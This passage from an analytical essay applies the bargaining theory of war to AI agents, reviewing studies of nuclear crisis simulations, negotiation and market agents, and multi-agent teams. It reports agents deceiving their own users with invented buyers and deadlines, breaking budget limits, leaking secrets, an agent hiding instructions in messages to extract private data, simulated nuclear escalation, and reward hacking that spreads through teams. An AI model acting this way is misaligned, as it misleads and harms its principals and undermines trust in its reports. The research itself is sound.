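Some evidence suggests that training encourages this mistake. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models. One model in each pair had only been pretrained, and the other had also had alignment training, which makes a model helpful and acceptable to users. The researchers measured how well each model predicted what people had done in games, not how the models themselves played.

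In one-shot textbook games, the aligned model predicted better in 57 of 71 valid pairs, and its predictions were usually closer to equilibrium. In bargaining, negotiation and other games with several rounds, the unaligned model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Aligned models led 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but trailed 82 to 4 from the second round on, once the players had a history with each other.

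Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment training favours behaviour people approve of, and so hides the bluffing and retaliation that appear when people deal with each other repeatedly. They did not test that explanation directly, and they could not include commercial models, whose unaligned versions are not public. But crises have many rounds, so if the result carries over to them, an aligned agent will tend to misjudge human opponents just when it has the most evidence about them. Two aligned agents might misjudge each other less, as long as both play the way they expect others to.

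### Telling the explanations apart

Equilibrium play does not prove that an agent can reason backwards. Saponara and colleagues ran their centipede game on eight models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5 9B chose "take" on most of their moves, as the theory predicts, yet both scored below 23% on a test of whether they understood the rules. They may have chosen "take" out of habit, which happened to match the solution.

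By contrast, GPT-5.1 passed at every move in the variant that ended in an even split, including the last move, where doubt about the opponent could not matter. In the variant that ended with nothing for anyone, it became much more likely to take in the second half. So it did respond to how the game would end, and its passing looks like a preference for the even split. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took from the third move on in both variants.

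To isolate the ability to reason backwards, experimenters need a game in which neither kindness nor doubt about the other player can matter. In *Checkmate* (2011), Levitt, List and Sadoff used a race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who brings the total to 90 can force a win, as can one who brings it to 80, 70 and so on down to 10. The second player can therefore always win, whatever the first player believes or wants. Many of the expert chess players in the study solved such races, but they almost never ended a centipede game at the first move. Their choices in the centipede game had no systematic relation to their performance in the races.

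The same pair of games would work well for AI agents. An agent that wins the race can reason backwards. If it still cooperates in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, experimenters could raise the reward for defecting until it defects, which would measure how strongly it prefers to cooperate. To measure its doubt about its opponent, they could ask it to predict the opponent's next move before each choice, or let it read the opponent's program. GPT-5, for example, defects only in the last round. This is the best possible play against an opponent that copies GPT-5's previous move, but it could also come from looking just one step ahead. If GPT-5 cooperated in round nine while expecting the other side to defect in that round, doubt would not explain its behaviour.

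## Can training create causes of conflict that human states lack?

An agent that reasons backwards well can still act in ways that neither calculation nor human psychology explains. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic war games played by language models in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A rational player would have considered the situation before invading, and no bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list would produce the same invasion in every game. The models were probably reproducing recorded history. This is a training-induced quirk, a pattern of behaviour that results from how developers trained a model and serves no goal of the model or its user.

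Quirks from training could cause conflicts that human states would avoid. But the clearest quirks so far have cost agents money in markets and negotiations, and the evidence from simulated wars is harder to interpret.

### When harming a rival wins

Suppose developers train agents in pairs, and each agent normally earns 5 points. Either agent can attack, giving up 1 of its own points to destroy 3 of the other's. If only one attacks, it finishes with 4 points and its opponent with 2. Developers who keep the higher scorer from each pair will therefore keep the attacker, even though it would have earned more by staying peaceful. Once both agents attack, each earns 1 point.

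Developers who selected on absolute scores would remove this behaviour, because a spiteful agent loses a point against every opponent. Spite also stops being a winning strategy when there are many competitors. In a tournament where ten agents each play all the others, a single spiteful agent would total 36 points. Each peaceful agent would lose 3 points in its one match against the spiteful agent and total 42. With three agents, the spiteful one would still win by 8 points to 7. The danger is therefore greatest when developers compare agents head to head.

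Clifton compares this to the pressures that evolutionary theorists use to explain spite in nature. He also describes an unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement except the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. Clifton thinks these extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still narrow the bargaining range.

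In the example where the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75 of the prize for A, suppose each side values the other's losses half as much as its own gains. The range shrinks to between about 0.58 and 0.67. If each side values the other's losses as much as its own gains, only the point 0.625 is left. The two sides then care only about the difference between their payoffs, and no deal can improve that difference for both.

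This argument is mostly about what training could do. Several Claude models cooperated in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, when defecting would have benefited them more, so current methods have sometimes produced the opposite of spite.

### Lessons that carry over badly

Developers also use examples of people's choices to teach models what people want. Clifton warns that a model may fail to correct for biases that make people more aggressive than they would like to be. Suppose a government puts its chance of winning a war at 0.75 when it is really 0.6. If its cost of war is 0.1, it will refuse any share below 0.65. An observer who knows the true odds, and assumes that the government does too, would conclude that its cost of war is −0.05, which means that it enjoys fighting. An agent trained on this conclusion would adopt the government's mistake as a preference, so it would keep refusing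 the same offers even after it had estimated the odds correctly.

Habits that agents learn from pleasing users may also cause problems when they negotiate. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, over things like the price of a used car or how to split $100. In some, one agent could consult its user, played by another model, and needed the user's approval for the deal. In the others, both agents worked alone from written instructions.

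Agents with a user present earned 13.7% more on average, but their misconduct towards the other side, such as misleading claims, roughly doubled. They also mistreated their own users in 14.3% of games. One agent threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had none. Another told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no time limit.

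The agents' misconduct looks more like a habit than a tactic, although inventing a rival buyer could be a sensible bluff. The misconduct didn't correlate with what the agents earned, and it persisted when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", even though the gain in earnings then disappeared. Training that rewards models for seeming helpful is a plausible source. Pan and colleagues compared situations rather than training methods, so their experiment can't confirm this. Agents with a user also had to ask for preferences that the other agents found in their instructions, which may explain some of the errors.

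In a crisis, an agent that invented deadlines whenever its government was watching would worsen a private information problem, because the other side could not tell the invented deadlines from real ones.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

The best-known experiment on AI agents in a crisis is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led rival fictional nuclear powers, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

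On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. In nine games, the models were told only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

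At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which include both threats and strikes. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

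The deadline reversed the results. These are the wins in games between different models:

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 4 of 12 |

Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in games without a deadline, even though it recognised in its notes that its rivals were taking territory. It used nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" on the last turn of a game it was losing.

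Payne attributes GPT-5.2's restraint to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. On this account, training set a high threshold for escalation, and the prospect of certain defeat pushed the model over it. That would be the kind of training quirk at issue here, since in the open-ended games the model lost territory through restraint and never won any back that way. But as Payne accepts, nobody outside OpenAI can check the explanation.

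The deadline's effect is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them. In one, intelligence reports warned that the rival was about to launch a nuclear strike. In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the instructions required all options to be considered. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

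### Did the game leave room for a deal?

The stake was divisible in one sense, because the game recorded territory as a running balance that could end anywhere between total victory for one side and total victory for the other. The exception was a dispute over minerals, where the side with more territory at the deadline took everything.

However, the models had no real way to settle. One of the eight concessions included proposing a ceasefire, but the rival could not accept it and end the crisis on agreed terms. Play continued until one side surrendered, one side gained a decisive lead in territory, both launched all-out nuclear attacks, or time ran out. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory, so a concession usually gave territory away and brought nothing in return.

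Fighting wore down both sides' forces but did not shrink the territory that decided the winner. Players who care only about winning are then in the same position as two completely spiteful agents. Their bargaining range has no width, so bargaining theory predicts that neither will concede. A leader who also cared about the country's survival would have had good reason to give way, but the simulation did not specify how to weigh survival against territory. The absence of concessions is therefore weak evidence that the models cannot compromise.

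Critics have found other problems. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to a rule that sometimes replaced a model's nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and never with a milder one. This happened 46 times and caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. Both were by GPT-5.2, which had chosen a less extreme action each time. The post also points out that no model used nuclear weapons in more than 11% of its actions, although they were used in 95% of games. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' most capable models.

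Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, trace the aggression to the texts that models learn from. Writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with little about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would learn the exaggerated threats but not the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie don't test it.

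League and Dawson instead attribute the aggression to the goals of the game. In their own simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear powers, the models set their own aims and avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The models started a nuclear war only when the experimenters told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and let the models write any move instead of choosing from a list. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, reports that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn into a spiral of moves and countermoves, but calls these experiments anecdotal.

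A larger test found much less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 76 crises written by experts, with "no escalation" as one of five options. Every model used nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, although the models threatened to use them in 8–22%.

Part of the gap between 2% of answers and 95% of games exists because each game includes many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and both sides chose an action on every turn. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scenarios and scoring, and from how each side reacted to the other's moves.

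### Too quick, too slow and inconsistent

Market experiments give clearer evidence of quirks, because researchers can calculate what a good deal would have been. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which agents for consumers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Every model strongly favoured the first offer. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it every time in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13.3% of the time. Businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

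Taking the first offer is harmless if all the offers are equally good, but consumers lost out when the businesses differed. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contact more unsuitable businesses when the list is longer, so a poor offer is more likely to arrive first.

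First-offer bias would not in itself cause wars. An agent that accepts the first tolerable demand rarely fights, though it leaves nearly all the gains from peace to the other side. The bias also gives rivals a reason to rush their demands before they have thought them through.

Agents can also be too slow to reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies bargaining between buyers and sellers in supply chains, and compares language models with an ideal bargainer that updates its beliefs correctly after every offer. The models reached a deal 98–99% of the time, but took about three rounds, while the ideal bargainer needed one or one and a half. After the cost of the delay, only about two thirds of the possible gains remained. Human strikes and lawsuits waste money in a similar way.

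Agents can also make poor use of what they know. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026), agents that were told what the other side wanted described those preferences accurately, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often gave the other side what it valued without getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Making the agents state what they wanted in exchange for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

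*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that models playing buyers sometimes reversed their concessions, returning to a lower price after offering a higher one. Human bargainers rarely do this. In the theory's models of strikes, the other side learns something about the bargainer's limits from each new offer. It could easily mistake a meaningless reversal for toughness or bad faith.

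### The same mistake on both sides

Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, even if they learn nothing from each other, whereas two human governments usually make different ones. League and Dawson compare a model's bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, since weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a very precise but wrong answer.

Suppose two rival governments each have an independent 10% chance of overrating their prospects in a crisis. Both will do so in 1% of crises. If copies of one model advise both governments and always make this mistake together, that figure rises to 10%. The average number of mistakes is the same, but two overestimates are much more likely than one to leave no deal that both sides would accept.

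A shared quirk can also keep the peace. In Payne's tournament, two copies of Claude had reached the nuclear stage by turn 4, and one had won by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. These were single games in different scenarios, so they show only that both outcomes are possible.

But copies do not always fail together, because they share tendencies more reliably than decisions. Jensen and colleagues asked each question in their nuclear benchmark five times, with the options in random order. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

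### Can the theory absorb every quirk?

A defender of the bargaining theory can reply that quirks are only unusual preferences or beliefs, which the theory already allows. Clifton treats spite this way, and the reply works for spite because it yields a testable prediction. Experimenters could measure how many points an agent will give up to take one from a rival, and use that number to predict how far the bargaining range shrinks. The prediction could be wrong, for instance if the agent is spiteful about points but not about territory.

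The same reply doesn't explain the invasion of Russia. We could say that the French agent has a taste for invading Russia in 1812. That would fit every game, but it wouldn't help us predict any other decision. Jackson and Morelli warn against choosing payoffs after the fact in this way.

If we explain first-offer bias as impatience, we should expect the same agents to settle quickly when they haggle over a price. The supply-chain agents were slow, but this is only weak evidence against impatience because their negotiations had a different set-up. It would be better to test the same models in both a market and a price negotiation. If they were hasty in the market and slow in the negotiation, we could add a second preference for long discussions with a single partner, but the theory would then fit both results only because we had written each of them into it.

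GPT-5.2's restraint is a more promising case. A strong aversion to nuclear war would explain why it held back in the open-ended games, but not why it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Both results would make sense if it also believed it could recover lost ground as long as enough turns remained. If so, it should escalate more when behind than when ahead, and a later deadline should delay the escalation.

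The theory can therefore allow for some odd preferences and still make predictions, but only if the analyst measures a preference in one setting and then uses it unchanged in another. If each model needs its own list of preferences, and a new list for every setting, the theory only records what the agents did. Answers that change when someone repeats the question are even harder for the theory to handle, because no fixed preference explains them.

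### Can rivals learn a model's quirks?

A quirk does less damage if rivals know about it. If B knows that A's agent reverses its concessions for no reason, B can ignore the reversals. If B doesn't know, the quirk works like private information, except that A may not know about it either, in which case A can't disclose it.

The models' behavior shows some signs of stability across versions. Payne reports that the models behaved much like their predecessors in an earlier study by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which covered nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In that study, Google's model was also ruthless, and OpenAI's models cooperated even when opponents exploited them.

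Other evidence, however, suggests that behavior can change between versions of a model. Affonso found large differences in cooperation between versions of the same company's small models. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark and never chose nuclear use. The two tests are too different for a direct comparison, but a rival that relied on the older model's reputation would be taking a risk. League and Dawson want researchers to keep local copies of models because companies may update them in the middle of a study.

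Rivals who know which version of an AI agent they face, and can get access to it, can run it through thousands of simulated crises beforehand, which they can't do with a human leader. But the other side may have given the agent private instructions or extra training, and the real crisis may differ from the simulated ones in a way that changes how the agent behaves.

This happened on a small scale in Payne's tournament. In a 20-turn game about the survival of a regime, GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini concluded that the threats were bluffs. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into an all-out nuclear attack, and Gemini lost. Gemini's prediction matched how GPT-5.2 had acted on earlier turns, when the deadline was not yet close.

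## Is an AI agent a single actor?

A rival that rehearses a crisis against an AI agent assumes that the agent is a single actor. The bargaining theory also assumes that a state decides as a single actor and suffers the consequences of its decisions. Governments often meet neither assumption, because ministers disagree and the people who choose a war rarely fight in it.

### The case for unity

AI agents look closer to a single actor than human states do. A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all on the same weights (the numbers that training produces). The copies don't face elections or have careers to protect, and none of them keeps the spoils of a war. If one copy works out a good settlement, no faction of other copies would profit from blocking it.

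Copies of an AI model with the same weights can have different information and instructions. When their information differs, they have to negotiate, and they can fail to agree. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues had two copies of a model divide a set of items, such as a book, two hats and two balls, which each copy valued differently. The copies exchanged messages and then submitted secret proposals, and neither scored anything if the proposals clashed. GPT-5 scored 87.9 out of 100 with reasoning on and 32.3 with it off, even though in half of the games both copies had instructions to maximise their joint score. Failures to follow the required format also lower the score, so bad bargaining may explain only part of the gap. Claude 4 did well with reasoning on or off.

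A bigger difficulty is that an agent bargaining for a company doesn't lose from a bad deal or gain from a good one. At best, the agent and its principal together form a unitary actor, and only if the agent acts in the principal's interest.

Some people expect this problem to disappear in superintelligent systems that act for themselves. In an online exchange about whether such systems would ever fight, one participant saw no reason why a superintelligence would have to be unitary, as Fearon had assumed states to be. One part might start a war and leave most of the costs to another, as a biased leader does. The other participant suggested that two AIs could simulate the war, or fight it over 1% of the universe, and commit in advance to accepting the result.

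That suggestion doesn't help with a divided system, because a part that doesn't bear a war's losses has little reason to avoid them. A superintelligence would have a strong motive to remove such a part, since keeping it harms the whole system. It might also be much better than governments at removing such parts, but that is a guess about how people will build it, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that ability.

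### Broken budgets and leaked secrets

For now, most AI agents that negotiate do so for people or firms. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. Both had instructions to reject any deal that broke their own limit.

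Buyers' agents went over budget in 0.36% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 11.76% with the small Qwen2.5-7B. Sellers' agents sold below cost in 0.31% of cases with o4-mini and 7.91% with Qwen2.5-7B. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the violations came from weak ones. But o3, the strongest negotiator overall, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini did.

When the buyer's budget is below the seller's wholesale cost, no price suits both principals, so the bargaining range is empty and the theory predicts no deal. Some agents made one anyway. The equivalent in a border dispute would be an agent signing away a province that its government would rather fight for. The government would then have to either keep a treaty that is worse than war or break it, so the agent's mistake could create a commitment problem. A principal may also sincerely promise to deal fairly, but as *Risks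 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the promise holds only if the agent interprets it that way during the negotiation.

Other agents had the opposite fault and kept pressing for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit. When buyers' agents had generous budgets, they bargained less hard, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than with tight budgets. Some told the seller their budget when asked, despite instructions to reveal it only if necessary, and then paid more than the retail price.

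*Loyal Agents* (2026) treats leaks like this as one of two ways a delegate can fail its principal. The other is letting content that the opponent has planted influence its decisions. A single trick can exploit both weaknesses. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School studied more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. In one negotiation, an agent hid instructions in its messages to try to make the other side's agent give up private information.

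A leak can prevent a war, even though it hurts the principal. In the gamble on B's hidden cost of war, an agent that revealed this cost would let A demand exactly what B was willing to concede. B would get no more than its war value, but there would be no war. Training agents to keep their principals' secrets therefore brings back the private information problem.

### Agents that misjudge what their users want

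Even a competent agent may not know what its principal wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees who wanted to exchange books each had a five-minute chat with Claude, and an agent then traded for them. The agents' rankings of ten books agreed with the employees' own rankings on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the employees, and less because of how the agents traded.

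According to 凤凰网, the more cooperative agents also deliberately accepted books that their owners had ranked lower, so that everyone could get a book. This is an agency problem too, but one that makes agents too willing to settle. A government whose agent cared this much about the other side would rarely go to war, but it might be angry about the terms its agent accepted.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that a principal might not notice when an agent bargains badly. Agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version that counted. In parallel versions, some people were represented by the smaller model Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05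 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. A principal who cannot recognise a poor deal has no reason to replace the agent, whereas voters can at least see that a war has gone badly.

An agent that obeys its principal closely may repeat the principal's bargaining mistakes, so closer supervision is not an obvious remedy. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) reports an experiment in which people trading in groups could use an AI as an adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the adviser to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. People who kept control often changed or ignored proposals that would have created more value overall.

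### Choosing a tougher delegate

The differences between agents and principals discussed so far are accidental, but principals may also create them deliberately. Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by sending a delegate whose orders are hard to change or whose interests differ from the bargainer's own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

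In 1987, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd worked out a business version of this, which economists call strategic delegation. When two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding the manager partly for sales instead of only for profit. A manager who wants sales will produce more, and the rival will cut back. But if both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less than if neither had.

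In bargaining, the result can be worse. Suppose two companies dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning in court, and going to court would cost each of them $20. Each expects to get $30 from court, so the bargaining range includes any division that gives both at least $30. If both send flexible agents that settle at the midpoint, each company gets $50.

Suppose one company sends an agent that cannot accept less than $60. The range shrinks to between $60 and $70 for that company, and the midpoint gives it $65 and its rival $35. If both companies send such agents, their demands add up to $120, which is more than the $100 in dispute. The agents deadlock, the companies go to court, and each gets $30 on average. These incompatible commitments cause a fight even though everyone knows the odds and the costs.

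A company that sees its rival's tough agent first should send a flexible one, because it then gets $35 instead of $30. The risk of ending up in court is greatest when both companies choose at the same time. The only equilibrium in which they follow the same strategy is for each to send a tough agent 75% of the time. They then go to court in 56% of disputes, and each averages $38.75 instead of the $50 it would get if both sent flexible agents.

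Toughness brings this advantage only if the other side can see it and believes it will last. A company can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in seconds, so a tough instruction is a weak commitment. It may not even make the agent a better bargainer. In *Project Deal*, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, or on what they sold for once Anthropic had adjusted for higher asking prices. In *Project Swap*, agents told to be tough did slightly better, but Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

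A principal who wants a tough delegate might therefore do better to choose a different model. That can also backfire. Among the sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on the deals it completed, but it completed so few that GPT-4.1 earned more in total.

It is also unclear whether people want tough delegates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. It suggests that delegation works as a commitment, because people cannot change course in anger once the game has begun. The inability to change course that causes deadlock between two tough agents can therefore also stop a fair-minded principal from retaliating. However, people dividing money in a laboratory may be kinder than governments choosing an agent for a border dispute.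 Citizens in Jackson and Morelli's model also had good reason to pick a leader biased towards war.

### When the agent is a team

An apparently single AI agent may be hundreds of copies working together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether such a group behaves like its members. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played, and most of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

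Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

In teams of 4 and 16, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, labeled by whether the automated check had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same in both cases.

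A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than to being in a team. Single agents who received that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

Labelling cheats as rejected offered limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated, perhaps because an agent can learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

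Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater and 64 honest agents in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. In the rounds after the first cheat, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

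These results show that testing one copy alone can give a very poor idea of what a team of copies will do, but they are weaker evidence that the team is divided. After an accepted cheat, nearly all agents did the same thing, so in a sense the team acted more like a single agent than before, though with a different policy. It is also unclear how long the change lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

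The effect also depends on the model. It appeared in all five OpenAI models that Vaid tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026) found a similar result in an informal check, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, which planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat, but none removed it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so it is unclear how often cheating would start without a planted example, or whether threats in a crisis would spread in the same way.

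Teams can also overlook things that a single agent would consider. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams of the same model ten consulting jobs and two software jobs in which profit conflicted with ethics. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. On the consulting jobs, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points higher excluding refusals to do the job.

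The way the teams divided the work partly explains this. Agents focused on their own narrow tasks and dropped ethical limits that applied to the whole project. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on, so the final proposal rarely reflected the refusal. Governments that go to war have sometimes excluded their doubters in a similar way.

A team of agents could lose track of the cost of war by dividing up the work. In the example where the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.75 of the prize for A, suppose one agent on A's team estimates the odds, another estimates the costs, and the agent that writes the demand reads only the odds. The team will then value war at 0.6 instead of 0.5 and refuse anything less than 0.6. If B's team makes the same mistake, B will let A have no more than 0.6, so 0.6 is the only split both sides would accept. Any overconfidence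 on either side would then rule out a deal, even though every agent had done its own job correctly.

### One joint system or several compatible ones?

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges considers two ways developers could try, before powerful AI systems exist, to prevent conflict between them. Developers could build separate systems with compatible ways of bargaining, or build one joint system, which would leave no second AI to bargain with.

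Skill alone doesn't make two systems compatible. With the range from 0.5 to 0.75, one system might think it fair to divide the prize according to the odds of winning, which gives A 0.6. Another might want both sides to gain equally over war, which gives A 0.625. Both rules are reasonable and both divisions are better than war for everyone, but if each system is committed to refusing anything it considers unfair, they will fight. Torges notes that random differences at the start can lead even the same training procedure to produce incompatible rules. Two models with the same design and training data may therefore be less alike than two copies of one model.

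More capable systems might agree on a common rule, but any choice of rule favours one of them, so they would first have to bargain over the rule. Torges thinks developers are in a better position because they know less. If neither developer can tell which rule will benefit it, both can concentrate on avoiding a disaster. This seems right as long as neither can tell, but a developer that had tested its own system thoroughly might be able to.

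Torges prefers a joint system, partly because it would be harder for a developer to back out, but suspects that developers will find compatible systems easier to arrange. With a joint system, the developers would still have to agree on how it weighs their different goals, and each would be tempted to influence it later. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects instead that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between the platforms. That would look a lot like the world of states for which Fearon wrote the theory, except that each platform might be more united than a state.

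### Which cases resemble a biased leader?

The closest AI counterpart to Jackson and Morelli's biased leader is an agent that works as intended and perfectly serves a general with such a bias. The agent will fight whenever the general wants to, and may do so more readily than human officers, who risk their own lives and can stall or refuse. Making agents loyal aligns them with the general without aligning the general with the country, and may remove one of the few checks on the general.

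A deliberately tough delegate also resembles a biased leader. Its demands are stable and visible to the other side, so the theory can predict when they leave no room for a deal. The team that leaves out the cost of war is a less certain case. It would act like a leader who bears none of the costs, although none of its members would gain anything. The theory could still describe the team if it made the same omission every time, because the omission could then be measured.

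A rival can often buy off a biased leader, but no payment would work on an agent that sells below cost because it has lost track of its instructions, or that cheats because the record shows a teammate cheating. Neither behaviour serves an interest that the rival could satisfy. In Vaid's teams, a timely warning changed the agents' behaviour without changing their rewards.

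## Would AI agents meet the conditions under which the theory predicts war?

If better training removes these faults and AI agents behave like the rational, united parties in the theory, how often they fight would depend mainly on how often they face private information and commitment problems. Commitment problems would probably be more common among AI agents than among states, because power could shift much faster among the agents. It is harder to say whether AI agents would know less about each other's strength than states do.

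### Why a declining side attacks

In the earlier example of a declining power, only the final division mattered. Most prizes also provide benefits before then, so a rising side can keep the peace by giving its rival a larger share of those benefits early, though sometimes no early concession is large enough.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The winner of a war this year keeps the prize for both years, and war costs each side 0.1. A would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 next year. If A attacks this year, its expected payoff is 0.7 for each year minus the 0.1 cost of war, or 1.3 in total.

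To prevent this, B can offer A the whole prize this year. But next year war will be worth only 0.2 to A (0.3 minus 0.1), so B will offer 0.2 and A will have to take it. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, and A attacks.

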